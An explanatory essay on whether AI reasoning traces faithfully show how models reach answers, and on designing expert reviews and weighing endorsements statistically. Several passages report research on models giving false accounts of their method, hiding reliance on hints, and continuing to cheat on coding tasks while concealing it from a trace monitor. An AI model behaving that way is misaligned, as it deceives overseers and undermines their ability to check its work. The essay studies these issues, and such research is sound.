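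Gema and colleagues found that reading an AI's reasoning trace as well as its answer does little to help detect whether the answer was tailored to the user's preference. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna judge how far each answer had been tailored. It distinguished tailored answers from others moderately well when given only the question and the answer. Adding the trace improved its score by less than two percentage points, and by no detectable amount when the preference had come through a tool.

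### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on the text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) described what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it did simple tasks. The researchers identified patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5," and traced which patterns led to which. They tested suspected links by altering a pattern and observing the effect. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. After the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with the California one, it answered Sacramento.

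One task was to add 36 and 59 and give only the answer. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and got roughly 92. The other worked out the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The total had to be near 92 and end in 5, so the model answered 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the same two paths had produced the answer, and nothing in the internal activity suggested that the model had used the school method.

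Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations people write, but learned to add separately, from the sums themselves, developing its own method because it had no instructions for adding internally.

A primary school teacher would probably endorse the model's explanation. But the teacher might not add that way either. Many adults would work out 36 + 60 and subtract 1, which is closer to the model's rough estimate than to the method it described.

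In the addition study, the model explained its answer only after giving it, so the explanation could not have helped to produce the 95. If the model had written out the carrying first, the written digits might have determined the result. The study shows that a model can give a fluent, familiar and false account of its own method, but it doesn't measure how often a trace written before the answer is false.

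Anthropic also examined some reasoning that came before the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and its internal computation did the same. In another problem, it had to find five times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute on its own, and the user had mentioned getting 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, then wrote down 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's number, the model's steps changed to reach the new one.

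This method is laborious. Anthropic said in 2025 that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed several hours to understand what it showed for a prompt of a few dozen words. Traces for hard problems run to thousands of words. Faster methods now look for specific signs of unfaithfulness. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a hint. Before the model had written any of its trace, the classifiers predicted this as well as an AI reader that saw the whole trace. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the internal activity behind each token into words and use the result to locate where a trace becomes unfaithful.

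### Why the text looks human

Anthropic's explanation of the addition result applies to other subjects too. A model that has learned to predict textbooks and case reports well will answer a question about chest pain in a cardiologist's phrasing, however it arrives at the diagnosis.

Developers also select for readable traces. DeepSeek first trained a version of R1 whose traces were hard to read and switched between languages. For the released model, the company began by training on examples in a readable, conversational style, and later added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but people preferred to read the result.

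Developers also train most chatbots on human approval by having people compare responses and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The raters can't see the computation, so they reward explanations that persuade them. If the true explanation of an answer is odd and the textbook one is familiar, this training favours the textbook one. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that such training made people under time pressure more likely to accept wrong answers, without making the model better at the tasks.

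How much this affects reasoning traces depends on what the developer rewards. Kambhampati's group notes in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that most published training methods for reasoning models reward a correct final answer and ignore the content of the trace. This removes the pressure to write a trace that pleases readers, but it doesn't reward a faithful one either. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted this kind of training encourages faithfulness.

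*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports an experiment in which this training taught a model to use a shortcut without mentioning it. The model practised arithmetic problems that came with hints, 75% of which were correct. As training went on, it followed wrong hints more and more often, which shows that it had come to rely on the hints, but it seldom mentioned them in its traces. Changes to the training method made the traces more faithful, so the problem may be partly fixable.

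Rewarding a model for traces that look right can make those traces a worse guide to what it did. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its trace revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its traces no longer showed it. A developer who trained a model on experts' approval of its traces would risk the same result, because the model could gain approval by changing what it wrote without changing its method.

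### When the text has to carry the reasoning

Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from most of the leading AI companies, made a good argument that traces are at least sometimes part of the reasoning, because on hard enough problems a model has to use its trace as working memory. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before it writes something. A calculation that needs more steps has to go through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. The intermediate results must then be in the trace in some form, so a reader has a chance of seeing them.

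Some experiments support this. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor when they needed the trace to complete the task. Du and colleagues found that traces for hard competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while many traces for easy school problems contained none. It is therefore risky to generalise from multiple-choice questions, which models can often answer without a trace, to long proofs.

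Another finding by Du and colleagues seems to point the other way. When they switched on extended thinking in their smallest model, the share of responses that were likely to end in the right answer from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that those problems were "effectively solved before the response begins." But each restart from the first step let the model think at length again, so it may still have needed that thinking to reach the answer, just as a student who always gets long division right on paper may need to write out the steps.

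The working-memory argument has two gaps. The text could carry the reasoning in a form that readers misinterpret, and the model can also do useful computation that the text doesn't reveal. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought on some tasks. The dots store nothing, but each gives the model another round of computation that later tokens can draw on. The extra rounds don't get around the limit on consecutive steps.

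The other gap, which matters more for expert judgement, is that the argument covers only what a model can't do without writing. A model may be able to judge in one pass, before it writes anything, that a patient with certain symptoms probably has sepsis. The trace could then be a justification for a judgement it had already made. Clinicians often make such judgements at a glance too. So the argument gives most assurance for long derivations and least for quick recognition, which makes up much of what experts do and is the part they find hardest to describe.

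Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who said that the company's model reasoned as a human would on the unit distance problem, is dismissive of the critical research. He told Quanta Magazine that he would put the "scientific" papers of summer 2025 in "big, big air quotes." He objected specifically to work by Apple researchers, who had reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on surprisingly simple problems. Bubeck called those results wrong and blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

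That reply concerns whether the models get the right answer, not whether their traces are faithful. A model could stop failing Apple's puzzles without its traces becoming any more accurate. The point about outdated models is reasonable, and every researcher who spoke to Quanta accepted that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest products. In Young's test, the newer DeepSeek model had a higher admission rate than R1. But Gema and colleagues' 2026 tests included recent models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, and the largest had the same gaps as the rest.

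Kambhampati doesn't dispute that reasoning models work, and called these "wondrous times" when asked about the unit distance proof. His working hypothesis is that they do what he calls approximate retrieval, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, a trace fills the model's context with text that makes a correct solution more likely to come next. He also thinks it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because describing the steps is harder than guessing the solution. The working-memory argument is a fair reply to this last point, since guessing becomes harder than working through the steps when a problem is long enough.

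Outsiders can't settle the disagreement for the models Bubeck has in mind because OpenAI doesn't publish their raw traces. They would need those traces to delete a step and restart the model, or to check whether a trace mentions a planted hint.

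## How to set up an expert review of AI reasoning

Most people who want to know whether an AI reasons like a clinician can't examine the model's computation, so they ask clinicians, who can't see it either. But a review can establish whether the clinicians would also have endorsed reasoning that came from a quite different process. If they would have, their endorsement is almost no evidence of how the model works.

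### The claim and the cases

The organiser should first write down what kind of match the review is about. "It reasons like our clinicians" could mean that the model uses the same considerations or that it also combines them in the same way, and clinicians left to choose a meaning will choose different ones. A more useful claim would be that, for adults with a suspected infection, the model checks for two signs of inflammation before it takes age into account. This claim specifies a kind of case and a strategy, and a trace could contradict it.

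The organiser should decide beforehand what result would count against the claim. Levy and colleagues publicly registered their design and analysis before testing whether readers could follow a trace, which made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the answers.

The review should use cases where different strategies lead to different steps. A patient with a high temperature, a fast pulse, rapid breathing and low blood pressure is a poor choice, because a clinician working through a checklist and a program adding up a score would both list the same four signs and predict sepsis. A patient with a temperature of 40.5 °C but normal pulse and breathing is better. This patient has only one sign on the checklist, so a clinician who follows it needs some further reason to worry, perhaps a blood test result, before predicting sepsis. The scoring program can predict sepsis directly from the temperature,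 so the two may reach the same answer by different steps.

### Recording the experts first

The clinicians should solve the cases while thinking aloud, before they see any AI output. After reading a fluent account of a case, they can no longer be sure how they would have approached it themselves. Recordings of these sessions become the standard for comparison, and some can be included in the review.

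*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) shows how to collect such recordings on a large scale. The researchers wrote 30 problems that needed no specialist knowledge and had 240 people think aloud while each solved one to 13 of them. They dropped 19 of the 1,365 transcripts because they were not in English or had three words or fewer. They also collected traces from 15 models on the same problems and used the same AI judge to mark the people's and models' answers.

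The median transcript had 326 words, but a quarter had fewer than 167 and another quarter had more than 525. If a review pairs a talkative clinician with a terse model, length alone could reveal which account is human. People also got 836 of the 1,346 remaining problems wrong, or 62%. Clinicians working in their own field should do much better, but the organiser still has to match the accounts for correctness. Otherwise, reviewers may identify the human accounts by looking for mistakes.

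### Getting the model's own text

The organiser needs the model's raw traces, and should draw them at random so that nobody can pick the most impressive ones. Summaries are easier to read, but replacing the raw traces with them makes an endorsement easier to get and less informative. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's raw traces lowest for predictability, comprehensibility and faithfulness, and found them the most frustrating to read. They thought summaries of those traces, and explanations written afterwards, were more faithful, although a summary is further from the model's computation than the trace it summarises.

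If the developer releases only summaries of the AI's reasoning, experts can still review those, but their findings will apply only to the summaries. The organiser should record who or what wrote the summaries and with what instructions.

### Foils

A foil is an account of the reasoning on a case that the organiser knows came from a process other than the model's. Mixing foils with the model's traces shows whether experts would also endorse them. RANDOM-PARRY, a program that picked its replies to psychiatrists at random, served as a foil in the 1970s. Colby and Hilf (1974), in *Multidimensional Evaluation of a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, concluded from its success that asking judges to tell patient from program was a "weak and nonchallenging" test.

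Several kinds of foil are useful:

| Foil | How to make it | What an endorsement of it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Trace from a system that works differently | Write out each step of a simple scoring program as a sentence | The experts are not paying attention to strategy |
| Justification written afterwards | Give a model the answer and ask it for reasoning that leads there | The experts accept reasoning that did not produce the answer |
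| Trace with a key step replaced | Swap in a step from a rival strategy and keep the conclusion | The experts are skimming, or the step matters less to them than the organiser thought |
| Colleague's account | Transcribe a clinician who solved the case by another strategy | The experts approve of any competent reasoning |

The review also needs accounts from colleagues who use the strategy named in the claim. The experts should endorse these, unlike the foils. If the experts find them alien, they are probably reacting to the wording, or the field has more strategies than the organiser realised.

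Replacing a step is hard because the rest of the trace still has to make sense. If the new step contradicts the line after it, experts may reject the foil for that reason and never consider its strategy. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in correct traces to see whether readers could find them. They checked by hand that each trace contained exactly one planted error. For questions that required combining facts from several documents, they could plant errors cleanly in only two of their six formats.

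### Disguising the accounts

All the accounts should look alike, with numbered steps, similar lengths, the same names for the same tests, and no "hmm" or "wait" to mark one as spoken. Editing them this way conflicts with the aim of using raw traces, since every edit removes some evidence. A reasonable compromise is to write down a few light editing rules, have someone who doesn't know the sources apply them to every account, and keep the originals.

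Reviewers from outside the field can test how well the source of each account is disguised. In a sepsis review, for example, they could be people without medical training. If this group can pick out the clinicians' accounts as well as the clinician reviewers can, the clinician reviewers are probably relying on style.

The experts also shouldn't know who wrote an account, for the same reason that MYCIN's evaluators didn't know a computer had written some of the prescriptions. They shouldn't know whether the answer was right either, because a right answer makes the steps before it look better. The simplest solution is to compare only accounts that reach the same answer. Lim and colleagues did this, but only 27 of their 140 candidate problems led to a correct answer in all six formats.

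Those formats were different ways of prompting OpenAI's GPT-5 to set out its reasoning. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, judged traces in all six formats. For one problem, they looked for errors in the traces, some of which had none. For another, they marked the key step. At the end of the session, they named the format they liked best.

| Format | Favourite of | False alarms on correct traces | Located the planted error | Agreement on the key step |
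|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 0.34 |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 0.30 |
| Most common answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 0.26 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 0.19 |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 0.11 |

The last column uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

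The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, but it had the highest rate of false alarms. Each person saw each format only once in the error task, so these figures are imprecise, and the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% may reflect only a handful of judgements. The participants were also not experts in any particular field. Still, the study is a good reason not to let reviewers choose the layout they like best, and plain numbered steps are the safer choice.

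### What to ask the experts

A typical endorsement is a free comment, such as "That's how I'd do it." Comments can reveal problems the organiser never thought of, but they are hard to count or compare. They are most useful at the end of a review, when they can no longer influence the other answers.

Numerical ratings are easy to collect, but experts may not agree on what a 7 means. Havaldar and colleagues had a similar problem with an AI judge when they developed T-FIX, their test of whether explanations use experts' criteria. They first had the judge score, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, how well claims matched a criterion. The difference between a 0.4 and a 0.6 was unclear, and the scores changed from run to run, so they switched to three labels: complete, partial and none.

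Several narrow ratings are better than one broad one. Colby and Hilf learned more from separate ratings of anger, delusions and other traits than from asking which patient was real, and wrote that "useful tests do not prove a model, they probe it." Clinicians could rate separately whether the model considered the right signs, took them in a sensible order and ended its search at the right point.

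In a *forced choice*, the expert reads two accounts of the same case and picks the one closer to how they solved it. They can't approve of both, so a tendency to be generous makes no difference. The order of the accounts may still affect their choice. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) had an AI judge compare every pair twice, once in each order, and counted a changed preference as a tie. A human expert would remember the pair, so the organiser should instead show half the experts one order and half the other.

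The wording needs care too. In the same paper, the instructions to the AI judge began by asking which account reads more like someone genuinely working through the problem, and ended by asking which has less unnecessary repetition and flows more smoothly. People who think aloud often repeat themselves, so the two questions may well have opposite answers.

The expert marks the step on which a later step or the conclusion depends. If the organiser can restart the model without that step, they can check the expert's choice without relying on anyone's opinion. In their deletion test, Levy and colleagues switched off the randomness in the model's output so that only the deletion could change the result. An AI judge then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and ignored the rest.

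Readers did barely better than chance on those questions, and participants in the study by Lim and colleagues seldom agreed on which step was key. An organiser who can't restart the model therefore shouldn't assume the most popular choice is right.

The organiser can show experts the start of an account, hide the rest, and ask them to predict the next step. An expert's politeness can't inflate the result. If clinicians predict the model's next step about as well as a colleague's, and better than a foil's, the model's traces follow a pattern the clinicians know. But some steps are predictable from the conventions of medical writing, as when a pulse follows a temperature. The organiser should therefore stop the account at a point where different strategies would lead to different next steps.

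A forced choice is probably the best main question for a small review, because it is quick and the result is easy to interpret. Ratings and comments can help explain the choices.

### A worked forced choice

Suppose the hospital asks ten clinicians to judge four pairs of accounts each, 40 different pairs in all. The organiser first confirms from the recordings that the clinicians use the strategy named in the claim. Both accounts in a pair deal with the same case and reach the same answer, but one comes from a colleague who also uses that strategy and the other is a foil. This round tests the clinicians, so the pairs don't yet include the model under review, and the organiser knows which account in each pair is the foil.

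They pick the colleague's account in 26 of the 40 pairs, or 65%. If they were guessing, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the probability of getting at least 26 right would be:

$$P(X \ge 26) = \sum_{k=26}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 0.04$$

This probability is one-sided because only a high score would count as success. For 25 correct, it would be about 0.08, so 26 is the lowest score that passes the usual threshold of 0.05. The 0.04 is the share of reviews in which guessers would do at least this well, not the probability that the clinicians were guessing.

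With 26 correct out of only 40 pairs, the clinicians' long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Clinicians whose true rate was 65% would reach the pass mark of 26 only about 57% of the time. With 100 pairs, the pass mark would be 59, and the same clinicians would reach it about 91% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the 40 judgements are independent. If four clinicians had all judged the same ten pairs, a giveaway in one pair could have produced four right answers.

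A pass means that the clinicians can tell from the text, at least sometimes, which account follows their strategy, so their opinion of the model's traces carries some weight. In a second round, the organiser pairs the model's traces with the same kinds of foil. This round has no right answer, but the results can be compared with those of the first. If the clinicians choose the model's trace over the foil about 65% of the time, it looks about as familiar to them as a colleague's account. If they choose it half the time, they can't tell it from the foils. If they choose it 90% of the time, the organiser should suspect that the trace is simply better written, because a model's reasoning should not look more like a clinician's than another clinician's does.

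Clinicians may fail the first round because they can't recognise their own strategy, because the foils are too similar to it, or because the editing removed details they would have used. Failure therefore doesn't show that the model reasons differently from them, but their endorsements of such traces are not evidence of process alignment until the organiser has found out why they failed. Colby and Hilf suggested in 1972 that a test of discrimination might establish who is an expert judge of human behaviour, but they relied on professional certificates because psychiatry already had them.

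Pairing the model's traces with human accounts and asking experts which is which gives results that are hard to interpret. The experts may be able to tell them apart only by style. If they can't tell, the result has the same weakness as the PARRY experiment, and other features of the pairs may have hidden a real difference. In the pair of interviews that Colby and Hilf printed, for example, the patient talked about a murder contract with the Hell's Angels and PARRY talked about crooked gambling at a racetrack, so the judges had to compare two quite different conversations.

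### How many experts, and whether they agree

Using more pairs lets a review measure its experts more precisely, but the review needs more experts for its result to apply more widely. If two clinicians judge 50 pairs each, the review can establish a good deal about those two but much less about other clinicians.

The experts' independence matters as much as their number. They should have had no part in building the model or writing the foils, and they shouldn't discuss the accounts until they have all answered. Ten people who trained in the same department may share habits that clinicians elsewhere don't have, so they provide less evidence than ten people from different hospitals. Colby and Hilf drew their psychiatrists at random from a professional directory, so nobody chose them for their views. Fewer than half replied, however, and those who did may differ from those who didn't.

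Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two clinicians read 40 traces and each endorses 36 of them, with 33 in common. They also both reject one trace, so they agree on 34 of 40, or 85%. But two people who each endorse 90% of traces at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, using $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

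$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

So the clinicians agree only slightly more than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of judges, even if they haven't all seen the same items.

Low agreement may mean that the experts are guessing or that they use different strategies. The organiser can tell which by checking whether each expert is consistent. If half regularly prefer accounts that start from the checklist and the other half regularly prefer the opposite, the organiser should report the groups separately, since an average would describe neither.

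### Setting the criteria in advance

A full review takes a lot of the experts' time. Havaldar and colleagues point out that an earlier study had seven physicians annotate only 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses. With T-FIX, experts agree on a list of criteria once, and an AI judge, GPT-5-mini, then scores any number of new explanations against it. The test covers 100 examples for each of seven tasks. These are the lowest and highest average scores among six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, when the prompt simply asked for an answer and an explanation:

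| Field | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Name the emotion in an online comment | 0.87–0.92 |
| Psychology | Rate the politeness of a message | 0.83–0.89 |
| Cosmology | Estimate properties of the universe from a map of its matter | 0.74–0.90 |
| Cosmology | Classify an object from changes in its brightness | 0.63–0.89 |
| Medicine | Identify safe places to cut in a gallbladder operation | 0.54–0.76 |
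| Medicine | Predict cardiac arrest from a heart trace | 0.32–0.68 |
| Medicine | Predict sepsis from health records | 0.36–0.56 |

More elaborate prompts, such as asking the model to question its own reasoning, generally didn't help. Most of the correlations between the scores and the accuracy of the answers were small or not statistically significant. The scores describe only what the models wrote, so they don't establish what Havaldar and colleagues infer from them, that today's best models "do not appear to rely on expert reasoning."

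The method may partly explain the low scores for sepsis. One criterion requires at least two abnormal signs, so a true claim about a fever alone counts as only a partial match. Because their experts had raised this problem, Havaldar and colleagues started grouping related claims before scoring them, but the experts still found cases where the AI judge scored claims separately. The experts also said that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than any scoring system.

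The evidence that the AI judge scores correctly is also limited. Pairs of annotators reviewed 211 of its scoring decisions and judged them 92% accurate, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.41. The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning who were trained by the experts and co-wrote the paper. The experts checked another 10 to 20 claims per task and mostly agreed with the scores, though not always with the reasons the AI judge gave.

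The hospital could use a list like this to check the considerations in thousands of traces, so the clinicians could focus on strategy, where the order of the steps matters.

### Signs of a bad review

If the experts endorsed every one of the model's traces, the review may have been too easy, or the model may really reason like them. Only a review with foils could show which. If the experts endorsed the foils too, or there were none, their approval is little evidence that the model reasons as they do.

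Ratings that closely follow correctness are another warning sign, because the experts may be rewarding right answers. The correlation alone can't easily settle this, since good reasoning ought to lead to right answers more often than bad reasoning does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how well AI agents plan experiments, reports correlations of 0.918 and 0.736 between reasoning scores and accuracy, far higher than those in T-FIX. Experts also rated 60 of the traces without knowing which model had written them or how two AI judges had scored them. Their ratings were close to the AI judges' at the extremes. On a scale from 0 to 2, the 17 traces to which both AI judges gave full marks for predictive reasoning averaged 1.82 and 1.94 with the experts. That supports the scores as a measure of quality, but an AI can produce a good plan without reasoning as an expert would. In the sepsis review,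 the organiser could test whether experts are judging the process or the answer by including some wrong answers that a colleague reached by the experts' own strategy and some right answers from foils. Experts who are judging the process should prefer the colleague's wrong answers.

Readers should also check who chose the experts. A developer that picks them can favor people who already admire the model, even unintentionally, and can stop asking once it has enough good quotes. When the developer has a legitimate reason to choose the experts, such as keeping raw traces confidential, it can still let an outsider select the traces and write the foils. It can also publish how many experts it approached, how many took part and what each participant answered.

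## How much an endorsement should change your mind

Suppose a clinician has read the sepsis model's traces and told the hospital that the model reasons as clinicians do. How much this should raise the hospital's confidence depends on how likely the clinician was to say so if the processes match, and how likely if they don't. Dividing the one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, then takes this form:

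$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}$$

Here $M$ stands for a match and $E$ for an endorsement. The odds of a match after the endorsement equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

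### One endorsement

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before hearing from the clinician, the hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that the model reasons the way humans do. It expects clinicians to endorse a model that does 85% of the time and a model that doesn't 60% of the time, because a model that works differently can still write sensible medical prose. The likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.60, or 1.42. An endorsement therefore raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.61, and the probability from 30% to 38%.

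The rise is small because clinicians would also endorse most of the models that don't match. Of 1,000 models like this one, 300 would match and 700 wouldn't. Clinicians would endorse 255 of the 300 and 420 of the 700. That makes 675 endorsed models, of which only 255, or 38%, would match.

Suppose the hospital runs a better review, in which clinicians endorse 80% of matching models and only 20% of the others. The ratio is 4, so one endorsement raises belief that a model matches from 30% to 63%. All of this improvement comes from cutting the endorsement rate for non-matching models from 60% to 20%, since the rate for matching models went down slightly. If that rate had stayed at 60% and clinicians had endorsed every matching model, an endorsement would have raised belief only to 42%. An organiser with limited time should therefore focus on helping experts avoid endorsing models that don't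 match.

The ratio doesn't depend on what anyone believed beforehand. With the original ratio of 1.42, a sceptic who starts at 10% would move to 14%, and an enthusiast who starts at 70% would move to 77%. They can agree on how strong the endorsement is as evidence even if they disagree about the model. That is a good reason for a review to publish its two rates and leave the starting point to the reader.

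### Why a refusal can say more

Suppose the clinician in the original example declines to endorse the model. Clinicians would refuse 15% of matching models and 40% of the others, a ratio of 0.375, so the hospital's belief that the model matches falls from 30% to 14%. A refusal moves that belief twice as far as an endorsement does, and it takes about three endorsements to cancel one refusal.

This happens because the hospital expected an endorsement whichever kind of model it had. When experts rarely endorse models, an endorsement changes belief more than a refusal does. If they endorsed 40% of matching models and 10% of the rest, an endorsement would raise belief to 63% and a refusal would lower it only to 22%. A refusal is this informative only if it is about the process. Clinicians who turn down a trace because it is badly written would presumably do so at similar rates however the model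 worked.

The asymmetry is greater when the expert has a stake in the result. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Suppose an expert employed by the developer would endorse 97% of matching models and 92% of the others. Their endorsement would raise belief from 30% to 31%, while their refusal would lower it to 14%, as the independent clinician's did.

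A mix of frequent weak evidence and rare strong evidence is easy to mishandle. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) analyses people who ignore evidence that seems too weak to matter, and finds that the evidence they keep may mostly support one conclusion, whether or not it is true. If 20 clinicians reviewed a matching model, about 17 would endorse it and three would refuse. Counting all 20 responses, and treating the clinicians as independent, the hospital should be 89% confident that the model matches. If it ignored the endorsements because each was weak evidence and counted only the three refusals, its confidence would be 2%.

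Publicity usually overstates the evidence by quoting only the experts who endorse the model. Suppose the model doesn't reason the way humans do, and 12 of the 20 clinicians endorse it. Someone who sees all 20 answers should lower their probability that it reasons like a human to about 1%, but someone who sees only the 12 favourable quotes would, by the same arithmetic, raise it to 97%. So a reader needs to know how many experts the developer asked.

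### Several experts

Five endorsements at 1.42 each would multiply the odds by 5.7 and raise belief from 30% to 71%, provided that they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the model matches, one clinician's answer doesn't help predict another's. Clinicians who learned the same textbook account of sepsis don't meet this condition. They will all tend to approve of a trace that follows the textbook, and if the textbook is wrong about how clinicians think, they will all make the same mistake.

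Goldman works out what another expert's agreement is worth. If $X$ has already endorsed the model, an endorsement from $Y$ multiplies the odds by:

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ endorses} \mid X \text{ endorses},\ M)}{P(Y \text{ endorses} \mid X \text{ endorses},\ \text{not } M)}$$

If $Y$ would go along with $X$ 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9, and the extra endorsement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector." $Y$ needn't copy $X$ or even have met them, since both may have taken their view from the same book.

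Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that opinions which aren't independent can sometimes add evidence. He has a point, because people don't always choose at random whom to follow. A clinician who has tried the textbook method on hundreds of patients and kept to it may have had chances to notice where it departs from practice. But then the clinician is more likely to agree with a claim if it is true than if it is false, so Goldman's fraction is above 1. The objection therefore doesn't refute the formula, though it does show that one can't assume the agreement of colleagues with a shared education adds no evidence.

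Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, put the loss in terms of how many independent experts a correlated group is worth. For $J$ experts whose numerical estimates all correlate with one another at $r$, the equivalent number is:

$$n = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\,r}$$

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine. At that level, five experts provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more experts can't raise that above about 1.3. For the hospital's five endorsements, this would put belief at about 39% instead of 71%. The 39% is only a rough guide and probably too low, because the formula is meant for correlated errors, and experts' estimates also correlate when they are all correct.

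Broomell and Budescu's model also helps explain why experts' opinions correlate. They treat each opinion as a weighted average of the available cues plus random error, and find that correlation between the cues matters most. Two experts who weight the cues differently will still agree if the cues tend to point the same way. Experts reviewing traces all read the same text, so some of their agreement comes from the text and would be there however the AI worked.

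Levy and colleagues tested whether readers could tell which step in a reasoning trace had influenced a later one. The more readers agreed on an answer, the less likely it was to be right.

### Too many endorsements

Even a small chance that experts share a fault limits how much their agreement can establish. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a police line-up. Witnesses normally pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that the line-up is so badly arranged that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Past a certain point, each additional witness who agrees lowers that probability, because a faulty line-up better explains so much agreement.

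The same can happen to the hospital's better review, with its rates of 80% and 20%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody polished the traces to suit medical readers, so that each clinician would endorse them 95% of the time however the model works. These are the beliefs that follow when every clinician endorses the model, again starting from 30%:

| Clinicians, all endorsing | Belief if there is no shared fault | Belief with a 5% chance of one |
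|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 59% |
| 3 | 96% | 82% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 79% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 41% |

If twenty clinicians each endorse a matching model 80% of the time, about four should refuse. If none do, the hospital should look for the fault before treating the endorsements as evidence. Gunn and colleagues point to an old rule of Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges condemned him unanimously. The fall in the right-hand column depends on honest clinicians refusing a matching model fairly often. If they almost never did, unanimity would be expected, but the possible fault would still keep belief well short of certainty.

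### When an endorsement counts against a match

In the cases so far, an endorsement has always raised belief that the model reasons as humans do, if only slightly, but it can also lower that belief. Suppose experts are wrong about how they reason, and a model has learned their mistaken account from what they publish. That model is an imitator, which writes what experts expect to read but gets its answers some other way. Experts wouldn't recognise the trace of a model that reasoned as they do and wrote down its steps faithfully, so their endorsement would be evidence that the model is an imitator.

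The family doctors around Plymouth show how this might happen. Most of them overstated how much a family history of heart disease affected their prescribing. A model that matched most of these doctors would ignore family history, and a doctor reading its trace would think the model had missed something important, whereas an imitator would mention family history every time.

Suppose experts endorse 50% of matching models and 60% of imitators. The likelihood ratio is 0.83, so an endorsement lowers the probability that a model matches from 30% to 26%. Five independent endorsements would lower it further, to 15%. A refusal to endorse has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25, and raises the probability from 30% to 35%.

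Nobody seems to have shown this reversal in experts judging AI. The nearest evidence comes from *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, where participants preferred summaries of DeepSeek R1's traces to the raw text and gave their highest ratings to traces that an algorithm, not the model, had produced. But they were rating how clear and trustworthy the text seemed, not whether it matched their own thinking.

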